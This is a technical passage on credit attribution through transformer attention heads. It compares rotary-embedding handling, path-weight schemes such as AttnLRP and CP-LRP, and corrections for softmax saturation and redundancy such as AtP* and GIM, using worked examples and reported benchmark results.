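GPT-2 represents position by adding a learned vector to each token's embedding, so a trace can credit position like anything else in the residual stream. Most newer models use rotary position embeddings instead, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), rotary embeddings are the most common choice for both ordinary and grouped-query attention.

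The method divides the entries of a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. In the standard definition, which Jantsch and colleagues reproduce, the first pair rotates by 1 radian per token and each later pair rotates more slowly. For vectors with 128 entries, the slowest pair completes a full rotation in about 54,000 tokens. The method does not rotate values, so the value path stays the same.

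Let R_i be the rotation matrix for position i. The rotated query and key are q_i R_iᵀ and k_j R_jᵀ, and the score becomes

```
s_ij = q_i R_iᵀ R_j k_jᵀ / √d_h = q_i R_{j−i} k_jᵀ / √d_h
```

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026) writes out this form, including bias terms, in the same row-vector convention.

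Going backward, we form the weighted sums from the rotated queries and keys, since those are the vectors that the model compared. We then undo the rotation before applying W_Q or W_K:

```
query-path target at i = W_Q R_iᵀ [ Σ_{j ≤ i} d_ij (rotated k_j)ᵀ ] / √d_h
key-path target at j   = W_K R_jᵀ [ Σ_{i ≥ j} d_ij (rotated q_i)ᵀ ] / √d_h
```

The query path undoes the rotation for the attending position, and the key path undoes the rotation for the attended position. Each path needs only one rotation per position, done after the sum.

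Jantsch and colleagues write this step as an inverse, which is correct here because a rotation's transpose is its inverse. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) uses the identity to move image tokens to new positions in a multimodal model. It also notes that some models rotate only part of each query and key. The unrotated entries need no correction.

As a check, suppose the query (1, 1) in the worked example has already been rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise for position i. Undoing the turn changes the query to (1, −1) and its target from (1.18, −0.63) to (−0.63, −1.18). Their dot product is still 0.56. If this step is skipped at position 3, the fastest pair's part of the target will point in almost the opposite direction, because that pair has turned by 3 radians, or 172 degrees.

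Rotation also makes some credits harder to interpret. A head might attend to the previous token mainly because the rotation favors a distance of one. The rotation isn't a component of the residual stream, so the credit goes instead to whatever supplied the content of the query and key.

### Bias terms

Some models add a constant bias vector to every query, key or value, and GPT-2 does this for all three. These biases affect the trace in different ways.

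A query bias b_Q adds b_Q · k_j/√d_h to the score for each key j. This amount differs between keys, so the bias makes the head favor certain tokens regardless of what the attending position contains. Part of the query credit therefore goes to the bias and not to any earlier component or prompt token. Multiplying the query-path target by the stream leaves this part out, while multiplying the query's own target by the full query includes it.

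A key bias b_K adds q_i · b_K/√d_h to every score at position i. Boué shows that this bias has no effect on the output and that its training gradient is exactly zero, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax. The bias doesn't affect the query's target either, because the sensitivities d_ij sum to zero across the row. But it can distort the credits of individual tokens if we compute them from full keys. Each token's credit then includes d_ij q_i · b_K/√d_h, and these terms cancel only when we add up the whole row. Multiplying the key-path target by the stream avoids the problem.

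Boué's result doesn't hold for rotary models. The rotation turns the same key bias by a different angle at each position, so the bias contributes q_i R_{j−i} b_Kᵀ/√d_h to the score, which varies with distance. The Qwen2.5 models have both rotary embeddings and key biases, so the bias can make a head attend more to certain distances, and dropping it would change the attention weights.

The value bias does not affect the query and key paths. It adds the same amount, b_V W_O t_i, to every u_j and therefore to their average S_i, so the difference u_j − S_i stays the same. On the value path it contributes that full amount wherever the head attends, because the attention weights sum to one.

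### Grouped-query attention

Many models save memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads in each layer, so four query heads share each key (Alam, 2026, *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*).

Each query head still has its own queries, attention weights and block of W_O, so its output is separate. Alam can therefore remove one head exactly by zeroing its slice of the input to the output matrix. The sensitivities also differ between heads in a group, even though the heads share the same values.

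A shared key affects the scores of every head in its group, so its targets from those heads add:

```
key-path target at j = W_K R_jᵀ [ Σ_{heads h in group} Σ_{i ≥ j} d_ij^h (rotated q_i^h)ᵀ ] / √d_h
```

The value-path targets add in the same way before passing through the shared W_V. The query-path targets pass through separate blocks of W_Q and add only when they reach the stream. Averaging over the group instead of summing would make the key path four times too weak in Llama-3.1-8B.

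In code, the simplest approach is to copy the shared keys and values once per query head, run the formulas for ordinary attention, and add the results within each group. This also lets you inspect each head's share before the addition, which is useful because the shares can conflict. One head may benefit from attending to "Alice" while another in the same group would do better attending elsewhere. Their key targets can then partly cancel, so the combined target may be small even if the key matters to each head.

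### How differences between tokens limit the query path

In October 2026, Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, published an analysis of the same three paths in the forward direction. They ask how a small change in the stream at one position alters a head's output. The answer is a matrix called the Jacobian, which they split exactly into three parts: value transport, query gating and key gating. To write these in the notation used here, without rotations or biases, let x̄_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j be the average of the attended tokens' streams, weighted by attention, and let

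```
C_i = Σ_j a_ij (x_j − x̄_i)ᵀ (x_j − x̄_i)
```

be their covariance, which measures how much and in which directions they differ. The three parts are

```
value transport, from token j    a_ij W_V W_O
query gating, at position i      W_Q W_Kᵀ C_i W_V W_O / √d_h
key gating, from token j         a_ij W_K q_iᵀ (x_j − x̄_i) W_V W_O / √d_h
```

Multiplying each matrix by t_i gives the contribution of position i to the corresponding target. In the last line, a_ij (x_j − x̄_i) W_V W_O t_i is the score sensitivity d_ij, so the product matches the key-path formula above.

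The covariance in the middle line limits the query path. Do and Thai prove that query gating can change a head's output only along directions in which the attended tokens differ after W_V and W_O have acted on them. If a head attends to two tokens, a small change in its query can move its output only along a single line, no matter how many entries the stream has. With n attended tokens, the output can move in at most n − 1 independent directions. If all the attended tokens are identical, redistributing attention among them doesn't change the head's output, so the query path carries nothing.

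The smallest example has two tokens at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with equal attention on each and every weight matrix set to the identity. A horizontal change in the query shifts attention toward one token and moves the output by the same amount as the query moved. A vertical change has no effect because both tokens match it equally well.

For a trace, the restriction is even tighter, because the tokens' values have to differ along the target. Two positions that both hold the name "Bob" may have different residual streams. If their values add the same amount to the logit of "Alice", moving attention from one to the other doesn't affect that logit, and the query gets no credit for how attention is split between them.

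Do and Thai also bound the strength of query gating:

```
‖query gating‖ ≤ ½ ‖W_V W_O‖ ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ/√d_h‖ D² (1 − Σ_j a_ij²)
```

Here ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and D is the greatest distance between any two attended tokens. The final bracket is 0 when a single token gets all the attention and grows as attention spreads out. It is 0.54 for the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This is only an upper bound, so the query path can be weak even when the tokens are far apart and attention is spread out, because the head's matrices may discard the directions in which the tokens differ.

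Do and Thai found that the query path in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium responded negligibly to changes in the stream outside the permitted directions, but could respond strongly to changes within them. The number of independent directions reached the theoretical maximum. This agreement mainly confirms that the algebra and code are correct, since the restriction is a theorem. In long prompts, a head's width may be a tighter limit than the number of tokens, because W_Q reduces the stream to 64 entries in this model.

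Their other experiments show how far frozen attention can depart from the real response. They looked for changes in the stream that shrink when the attention weights stay fixed but grow when the weights can change. At the same layer of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional space in which every change behaves this way. They also found such changes in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, but used only two prompts per model and randomly chosen 64-dimensional slices of the stream. They measured growth by the length of the whole output vector, so a change that grows may still have little effect on a particular word's score.

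In most of the sampled cases, the query path caused the reversal. In others, neither the query path nor the key path was enough alone, but the two together were. The Jacobians of the two paths add, but the squared length of the combined response also includes a term for how well the separate responses align. The credits for a single target have no such term. A dot product with a fixed direction is linear, so the query and key contributions to a small change along that direction add directly.

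## Dividing credit among the value, query and key paths

The value, query and key contributions to a small change add up directly, but they aren't shares of a head's output. To divide an output among its inputs, we have to choose the path weights w_V, w_Q and w_K, and this choice can change which tokens and heads rank highest.

### Why plain addition overcounts

In the worked example, token 1 has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value of 2 along the target, so it adds 1.2. The usual way to turn gradients into credits is to multiply each input by its gradient. The weight's gradient is 2 and the value's is 0.6, so each gets a credit of 1.2. The two credits total 2.4, twice what the token adds. Each factor gets credit for the whole product because removing either one would remove all of it.

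The full head has the same problem, with a softmax in between. The value path carries 0.90, which is already the head's entire total S_i. The query and key paths carry another 0.556 each, which brings the sum to 2.01. Without bias terms, the general formula is

```
total credit = w_V S_i + (w_Q + w_K) G_i,   where G_i = Σ_j d_ij s_ij
```

G_i is the attention-weighted covariance between the scores and the values along the target. It is positive when the head gives higher scores to more useful tokens. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that the credits from activation times gradient exceed a head's output by twice such a covariance, which here is 2 × 0.556 = 1.11. The paper assumes for simplicity that the scores and inputs average to zero, but the formula above doesn't need this assumption.

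The figure of 2.01 measures how fast the head's total grows as we scale up the stream. If we scale the stream up by 1%, the values grow by 1%, the scores grow by about 2%, and the head's total rises by about 0.0201, which is 1% of 2.01. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 are therefore correct for predicting the effect of small changes, as attribution patching does, but wrong for dividing up 0.90.

Dividing all the credits by a constant wouldn't fix this, because the excess differs between heads. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the query and key paths add almost nothing and the total is right. In the worked example, the total is 2.2 times too high. Ali and colleagues warn that plain gradients over- or underrepresent some heads for this reason.

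They also found the opposite problem in normalization layers, where credit vanishes. Doubling the stream barely changes the rescaled vector, so the stream times its gradient is almost zero. The fraction of credit that survives is ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a small constant in the denominator of the rescaling. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about a millionth of the credit survives. Holding the scaling factor fixed avoids this loss. Because the ordinary gradient doesn't hold it fixed, a poor result for that method isn't necessarily due to its path weights.

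### Freezing attention or halving at each product

The simplest way to avoid the double count is to freeze attention, as Ali and colleagues do in a method now known as CP-LRP. In code, this means calling `detach()` on each head's attention weights and each normalization layer's scaling factor, so that no gradient flows through them. Multiplying each activation by its gradient then gives the credits. The value, query and key paths have weights of 1, 0 and 0, and the credits total exactly 0.90.

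Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep all three paths and halve the credit at every product instead. Their product rule includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If we leave it out and write each credit as an activation times its effective target, the rule for one attended token becomes

```
credit to the weight a_ij = ½ a_ij u_j
credit to the value v_j   = ½ a_ij u_j
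```

Their softmax rule then converts the credits of the weights, written R_ij, into credits for the scores:

```
credit to the score s_ij = s_ij (R_ij − a_ij Σ_m R_im)
```

Since R_ij is ½ a_ij u_j, the sum over m is ½ S_i, and the right-hand side becomes ½ s_ij a_ij (u_j − S_i), or ½ s_ij d_ij, which is half the score times its sensitivity. AttnLRP's rules therefore differ from the gradients of the previous section only in the path weights, despite their different form. The score is the product of a query and a key, so halving again gives the query and key paths a weight of ¼ each.

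Jantsch and colleagues take their treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP and use the same weights by default. The table shows each scheme applied to the worked example.

| Scheme | w_V | w_Q | w_K | Value credit | Query credit | Key credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.01 |
| Frozen attention (CP-LRP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
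| Halving at each product (AttnLRP, layer-wise target propagation) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio, because the target that bypasses the head along the residual connection always has a weight of 1. Weights of 1/3 each would rank a single head's inputs exactly as the ordinary gradient does, but everything that reached the output through the head would count for less relative to what bypassed it.

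### The argument for equal halves

Achtibat and colleagues derive the halves in two ways, one of which is a linear expansion of the product around its actual inputs. With N factors, each factor's term equals the whole product, so the terms add up to N times the product. Dividing each term by N corrects the total and gives each factor 1/N of the credit.

The other uses Shapley values, a method from game theory. It starts with every factor at a baseline, switches the factors on one at a time, and averages what each one adds over all possible orders. With a baseline of zero, the product of an attention weight and a value stays at zero until both are switched on. Whichever is switched on second adds the whole product, so on average each gets half the credit.

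Zero is an odd baseline for attention, though, because the weights in a row always sum to 1 and no change in the scores can set them all to zero. Equal attention to every token is arguably a more natural baseline. In the worked example, switching on the values under equal attention adds 0.33, and then switching on the real attention adds 0.57. If the attention is switched on first, it adds nothing and the values then add 0.90. Averaging the two orders gives the values 0.62 and the attention 0.28, a split of roughly 70 to 30.

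Conservation doesn't determine the split either. When two factors are multiplied, it requires only that their shares of the credit add up to 100%, so a 70/30 split satisfies it as well as a 50/50 split. Jantsch and colleagues accept this and defend equal weights as the natural choice when nothing is known about the task.

The quarters also depend on the order of the multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program computes (2 × 3) × 4, halving the credit at each step gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in either order, and setting any one factor to zero removes all 24.

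Some attention variants leave out the softmax, so a program can multiply the queries, keys and values in either order. You et al. trained two such networks on small images of handwritten digits, with identical weights but different orders of multiplication. AttnLRP's credits for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave both networks identical credits, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of removing individual pixels, so credits that don't depend on the order of computation can still be inaccurate.

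Standard attention has no such ambiguity, because the model must apply the softmax to the scores before it can combine anything with the values. The example still weakens the case for the 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 split, because that split comes from the order of computation. Applying the 1/N rule to all three factors at once would give each a third. Chen and colleagues use equal thirds, but their weights multiply shares of credit rather than gradients.

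### Credit lost in the softmax

Halving fixes the overcount at the products, but some credit is still lost at the softmax. In the worked example, the attention weights receive 0.45 and only 0.28 reaches the scores. The lost 0.17 is the difference between 0.73 and 0.90.

Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss. When every score is zero, the softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so a head attends somewhere even if its query matches no key. That part of the attention isn't due to any query or key. Achtibat and colleagues treat it as a built-in bias and count the credit assigned to it as preserved.

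Earlier relevance propagation methods forced the credits to add up by spreading the bias's share evenly over the scores, or by passing each weight's credit straight to its score. Both can produce enormous credits. For example, spreading the missing 0.17 evenly would give token 3 a credit of 0.057 for a score of zero. The next step has to divide that credit by the score to find the target for the query and key, so the result is unbounded. When Llama-2-7B was given a question about Mount Everest, AttnLRP and CP-LRP produced credits between −4 and 4, while the two strictly conserving variants produced credits with magnitudes up to 10¹⁵. Another option is to leave out the bias and rescale the remaining credits, but this can flip their signs.

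Jantsch and colleagues measured the loss on 200 prompts from Known 1000. Each layer absorbed about 2.3% of the credit on average, which they call a small proportion, and late layers absorbed more than early ones. These losses accumulated, and by the time the trace reached the prompt tokens, the sum of the credits missed the target logit by an average of 73% of its size. That is about the total of a 2.3% loss at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. The credits can still be useful for ranking tokens, but they shouldn't be read as percentages of the logit.

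For activation times gradient, the average miss was 101%. Credits that summed to nearly zero would miss by about 100%, so the vanishing credit in normalization layers is a likely cause.

Some credit can also go to positional information instead of the tokens. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing relevance propagation methods violate conservation because they ignore positional encodings. In GPT-2, credit is not conserved if a trace leaves out the position vectors' share and counts only that of the word vectors. With rotary embeddings, undoing the rotation preserves the total credit.

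However, credits can add up to the correct total and still be divided incorrectly. Freezing attention conserves credit exactly in the worked example, but so would giving each of the three tokens 0.30.

### Varying the weights in Llama-3.1-8B

Which weights work best is therefore partly an empirical question. Jantsch and colleagues tried a range of weights on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On IOI they ranked attention heads and MLP neurons, and on IMDb, a set of movie reviews labelled by sentiment, they ranked the tokens of each review. Each total score below is recovery minus disruption, with the weights inside the MLP layers held fixed.

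| w_V | w_Q | w_K | IOI, heads and neurons | IMDb, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60.5 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 87.7 | 38.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 91.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 102.0 | 36.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 49.9 | 39.7 |

The first four rows vary the share of credit given to the value path. Scores on both tasks are best near the middle and worse at either end, but the more harmful omission differs between the tasks. On IMDb, the token ranking without the value path is barely better than a random one, which scores about 1.5, while the ranking without the query and key paths keeps about three quarters of its score. On IOI, omitting the query and key paths does more damage than omitting the value path.

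In the last three rows, the value path gets half the credit, and the queries and keys split the other half. On IOI, the keys matter much more. Moving most of the query's share to the keys raises the total from 88 to 102, while dropping the keys lowers it to 50. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that help on this task by changing the queries of the heads that copy names. Freezing the query path hides that kind of influence. Llama may solve the task differently, or the keys may be a better guide to which components the model needs. On IMDb, the queries matter more, and the best score, 40.1, comes from giving them nine tenths of the shared half.

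The IMDb differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. The same balanced weights scored 38.3 in this sweep and 30.2 in the paper's main comparison, a larger gap than the one between the balanced weights and the best query-key split. On IOI, the weights inside the MLP layers had a larger effect than any of the attention weights. These layers multiply a gate by a content signal, and cutting the content signal's share from one half to one tenth raised the IOI total from 88 to 153. A different MLP setting might therefore favor different attention weights.

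The balanced weights are a reasonable default on this evidence, though they are clearly not the best on IOI. The sweep doesn't include the ordinary gradient, because it covers only weights that sum to one. In the main comparison, attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient, scored 84 on IOI and 81 on Known 1000, against 87 and 124 for the balanced method. The two methods also treat MLP and normalization layers differently, so we can't attribute either gap to the attention weights alone.

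### Evidence for leaving attention frozen

You and colleagues reached a different conclusion with BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions. Others had fine-tuned it to classify sentiment. You and colleagues compared each token's credit with its leave-one-out effect, the change in the predicted class's logit when they masked that token alone. For the perturbation score, also in the table, they removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant, and took the difference between the two results. Higher is better in every column. SST is a set of short movie-review sentences.

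| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, perturbation score | IMDb, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDb, perturbation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Freezing attention more than doubles the correlation on SST but makes almost no difference on IMDb. You et al. suggest this may be because the words in long reviews convey overlapping information.

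They blame the softmax rule for two kinds of error. The first is that equal scores produce equal attention, so relevance propagation spreads credit evenly over tokens that may not matter. This doesn't describe AttnLRP's rule very well, because that rule multiplies each credit by the score. A score of zero gets no credit, and if all the scores are equal, their credits sum to zero. The second error is that the slope at the recorded scores can miss the large effect of removing a token, which is a real weakness of any local method.

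The arithmetic of a single head doesn't explain the gap on SST. In the worked example, the formula for blocking a token gives drops of 1.65, −0.81 and −0.10 in the head's total for the three tokens. Frozen attention credits them with 1.20, −0.30 and 0, while the halved weights give 0.90, −0.31 and 0, counting both value and key credits. Both sets of credits rank token 1 first and token 2 last, and both correlate above 0.99 with these drops. Frozen attention's advantage in BERT must come from something this example lacks, such as errors that build up over several layers.

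You and colleagues also froze attention in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, freezing the last six gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than freezing all 12, while freezing the first six gave only 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in middle and late layers. Their IMDb results support this for the middle layers but not the late ones. Freezing the first seven to nine layers gave the best correlation there, 0.30, and freezing just the last two lowered it to 0.20. The path weights can differ between layers, and on both datasets the best results came from freezing some layers rather than all or none.

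### Why the comparisons disagree

The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. On SST, with the same model and the same credits, CP-LRP does better on correlation with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP does better on perturbation score. The correlation depends on the size of each credit and is based on removing one token at a time. The perturbation score is based on removing many tokens together and depends only on their order, so a method can score well on it even if the relative sizes of its credits are wrong.

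This can't be the whole explanation, because the results of removal tests on IMDb reviews also differ between models. CP-LRP did better in BERT, but Achtibat and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-2-7B, where AttnLRP scored 2.50 and CP-LRP 1.72 on a similar test. The balanced weights also did better than frozen attention in Llama-3.1-8B.

Other comparisons by Achtibat and colleagues show why it is hard to attribute the gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP to attention alone. In Mixtral 8x7B, AttnLRP's top-ranked token fell within the correct answer on 96% of reading-comprehension questions, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. In Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap in Mixtral to its expert layers, which have their own softmax and nonlinear weighting. In image models, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP 6.06 once both used the same rule for linear layers,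 and they recommend skipping the softmax in these models if speed matters. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that early implementations following Ali and colleagues applied relevance propagation rules only inside attention blocks, so a comparison with one of them also tests how the MLP layers are treated.

GPT-2 small allows a cleaner comparison because its MLP layers have no gates or experts. Chen and colleagues ran both methods on 300 sentences, using the same software library and the same target. They set token embeddings to zero in order of relevance, starting from each end of the ranking, and measured the area between the two probability curves. AttnLRP scored 0.066 and CP-LRP 0.049. BERT's MLP layers have no gates either, so gating can't explain why frozen attention did better there. BERT differs in that it attends in both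 directions, normalizes after each addition to the stream, and was fine-tuned as a classifier, but these experiments don't show which of those differences matters.

Chen and colleagues also tested a case where the query and key paths should make a difference. In GPT-2 small, the second "Bob" in the Alice and Bob prompt triggers a mechanism that suppresses "Bob" as an answer. They traced the logit of the repeated name minus that of the other name. CP-LRP gave the second mention 26% of the positive credit, and AttnLRP gave it 2%. In control prompts where no name repeats, a name in the same position got 74% under CP-LRP and 55% under AttnLRP for predicting itself. Both methods therefore detect some suppression, and AttnLRP detects more. Frozen attention can capture part of the suppression because the recorded weights already reflect how little later heads attend to "Bob", but it can't credit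 whatever lowered those weights. Chen and colleagues caution that a larger drop doesn't prove a method is better, because nobody knows how large the drop should be.

The best weights also seem to depend on whether we rank tokens or components. The first sweep can't separate this effect from the effect of the task, since IOI and IMDb are different tasks, but Jantsch and colleagues ranked both tokens and components on Known 1000. Token rankings were best when the value path and its counterpart in the MLP layers had 50% to 70% of the weight, while rankings of heads and neurons were best at about 20%. This sweep changed the attention and MLP weights together, so it doesn't isolate the best value of w_V, but it suggests that weights tuned on tokens may be poor for ranking heads.

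To find important heads, it is therefore worth running the trace twice, first with balanced weights and then with frozen attention. The second run adds one backward pass and can reuse the stored activations. If an early head ranks high in the first run and low in the second, it probably matters mainly because it changes where later heads attend. If it ranks high in both, its importance doesn't depend on how we choose the weights.

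## When the softmax hides the importance of queries and keys

The query and key paths both multiply everything by the score sensitivities d_ij, so if these are close to zero, the query and key credits are too, whatever the path weights w_Q and w_K are. This can happen even in a head whose attention pattern matters a great deal. Saturation and redundancy shrink the sensitivities, while cancellation leaves large credits that sum to almost zero.

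### Saturation

The example head would add 3 to the logit of "Alice" by copying from "Alice" and 1 by copying from "Bob". If the score of "Alice" is 8 instead of 2, the softmax gives "Alice" a weight of 0.9997, and the logit's sensitivity to that score is only 0.00067. Multiplying this sensitivity by 8 predicts that resetting the score to zero would lower the logit by 0.005. The logit would actually fall by 1.00, almost 200 times as much, because the two tokens would then share the attention equally.

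When only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. A score of 8 lies on the upper flat part, where the slope is close to zero even though the weight would drop if the score fell far enough. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of activation patching in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Many of the important components that the gradient missed were queries and keys whose patches changed attention considerably, as we would expect from saturation.

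### Redundancy

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values along the target are 1, 1 and 0. The head's total is 1, the same as the value of each token it attends to, so every sensitivity is zero. Blocking the first token doesn't change the total either, because the second takes over its weight and has the same value. Blocking both reduces the total to 0. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this compensation attention self-repair.

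A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so they prove a version for nearly zero weights. Since the weights sum to one, we can write the sensitivity as a sum of pairwise differences:

```
d_ij = a_ij (u_j − S_i) = a_ij Σ_k a_ik (u_j − u_k)
```

Choose a small threshold ε and suppose that all tokens with a weight above ε have the same value along the target. For any such token j, the differences from the others above the threshold are zero. Only tokens with weights of at most ε remain in the sum, so

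```
|d_ij| ≤ ε a_ij Σ_{k below threshold} |u_j − u_k|
```

For attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, the weights are 0.4955, 0.4955 and 0.0091. With ε = 0.0091, the bound is 0.0091 × 0.4955 × 1 = 0.0045, which equals the sensitivity to the first score. The sensitivity stays small when the tokens that differ have a small total weight. In a long prompt the bound can be loose, because fifty tokens with weights of 0.01 each together receive half the attention.

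The proof also covers saturation, where only one token is above the threshold. The two failures differ in that blocking a token changes the output under saturation but not under redundancy.

To see how common redundancy is, Edin and colleagues took the most important 1% of attention weights, ranked by a_ij u_j, and kept the rows in which at least two tokens had weights above 0.01. They counted a row as redundant if the standard deviation of u_j across those tokens was less than a tenth of its mean. Every input contained redundant rows, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these rows, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

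### Cancellation

A component's direct effect on the logit and its effect through later layers can have opposite signs. Suppose a component adds 2.00 directly and a later layer's response subtracts 1.80, so removing the component would change the logit by 0.20. If the slopes overestimate the later response by 10%, the trace gives the component a credit of 2.00 − 1.98 = 0.02, which is ten times too small.

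The softmax and the nonlinear functions in MLP layers are both sources of such errors. Cancellation can also happen within the key path, because a key's target is a sum over every position that attends to it.

Kramár and colleagues looked for cancellation by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio above 1 means the other paths oppose the direct one. Two of the three worst misses they highlight among Pythia-12B neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so the ratio couldn't reveal cancellation between its indirect paths.

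### AtP*: recomputing the softmax

Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates the result of activation patching without running every patch. It multiplies the difference between a component's activations on two prompts by the gradient on the first prompt. This scores every component with two forward passes and one backward pass. Patching each component individually can be impractical, since Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

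In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed two corrections and called the result AtP*. The first replaces the slope of the softmax with the softmax itself. To estimate the effect of patching a query, they compare the query from the second prompt with the recorded keys of the first and compute new attention weights a*_ij. The estimate is

```
Σ_j (a*_ij − a_ij) u_j
```

This is the exact change in the head's total along the target, and only the layers above still rely on slopes.

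A patched key changes one score at every position that can attend to it. Recomputing each of those softmaxes in full would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. The exact formula for changing a single score avoids this:

```
estimate for key j = Σ_{i ≥ j} d_ij (e^δ_ij − 1) / (1 + a_ij (e^δ_ij − 1))
```

where δ_ij is the change in the score. This needs only one evaluation per pair of positions. In the saturated example, it gives the correct loss of 1.00. (In code, it needs high precision there, because both d_ij and the denominator are close to zero.) Kramár and colleagues give a method that scales in the same way, and their corrections for all queries and keys together cost less than two extra forward passes.

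The second correction, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting credits. Suppose the component in the example belongs to a 24-layer model and the opposing response comes from a single later layer. Dropping that layer leaves a credit of 2.00, dropping the component's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other 22 leaves 0.02. GradDrop divides the sum by 23 instead of 24, because dropping the component's own layer always leaves 0, and gets 0.11, about five times the original estimate. Because it averages absolute values, the result doesn't show whether the component helps or hurts the answer.

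GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results, so it takes much more compute than the softmax correction.

Kramár and colleagues measured the gains by counting the forward passes needed to find the most important components and confirm each by patching. An important component that a method wrongly ranks low takes many passes to find, because the components ranked above it are tested first. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP beat patching in random order and several methods that patch groups of components, and AtP* usually found the last few important components sooner than AtP did. When Pythia-12B had to name a city's country, the softmax correction produced most of the improvement for attention components.

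GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because a cancellation on one pair often doesn't occur on another. They recommend full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend AtP with only the softmax correction for attention components, and plain AtP for neurons. Edin and colleagues later included AtP* in a comparison but implemented only the softmax correction, so their results don't test GradDrop.

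### GIM: a softer softmax on the way back

Recomputing the softmax for one patched key doesn't help with redundancy, because attention still shifts to the other token. Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate the effect of changing several interacting scores at once. The forward pass stays the same. The backward pass holds normalization factors fixed, halves the gradient at each product, and recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, dividing every score by 2 first. The paper's accompanying PyPI package, *gim-explain*, uses path weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 by default. These are AttnLRP's balanced weights, so the temperature is the new element.

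In the notation used here, GIM replaces the score sensitivity with

```
a'_ij = exp(s_ij/2) / Σ_m exp(s_im/2)
S'_i  = Σ_k a'_ik u_k
d'_ij = a'_ij (u_j − S'_i)
```

The value path keeps the recorded weights. Scores of 4, 4 and 0 become 2, 2 and 0, which gives softer weights of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The third token, whose value differs from the other two, has seven times as much weight as before. This raises the sensitivity to the first score from 0.0045 to 0.030.

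The true derivative of a softmax at temperature T also has a factor of 1/T, which would reduce 0.030 to 0.015. This factor doesn't appear in the paper's algorithm. PyHealth, an open-source library with its own version of GIM, leaves it out, and according to a comment in its code, the original code does too. Including it would halve all query and key credits in a head, the same effect as lowering w_Q and w_K from 1/4 to 1/8.

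The table compares the methods on the two examples. Each entry is the estimated loss from resetting the first token's score to zero, before applying any path weights.

| Method | Saturation (scores 8, 0) | Redundancy (scores 4, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slope | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Recomputed softmax, one key (AtP*) | 1.00 | 0.009 |
| Slope at temperature 2 (GIM) | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients, from all scores at zero | 1.00 | 0.16 |
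| True loss, this score alone | 1.00 | 0.009 |
| True loss, half the joint effect of both high scores | – | 0.16 |

The temperature helps with saturation too, though it doesn't recover the full effect. Integrated Gradients gets both joint effects right because it raises all the scores together, but it needs several backward passes.

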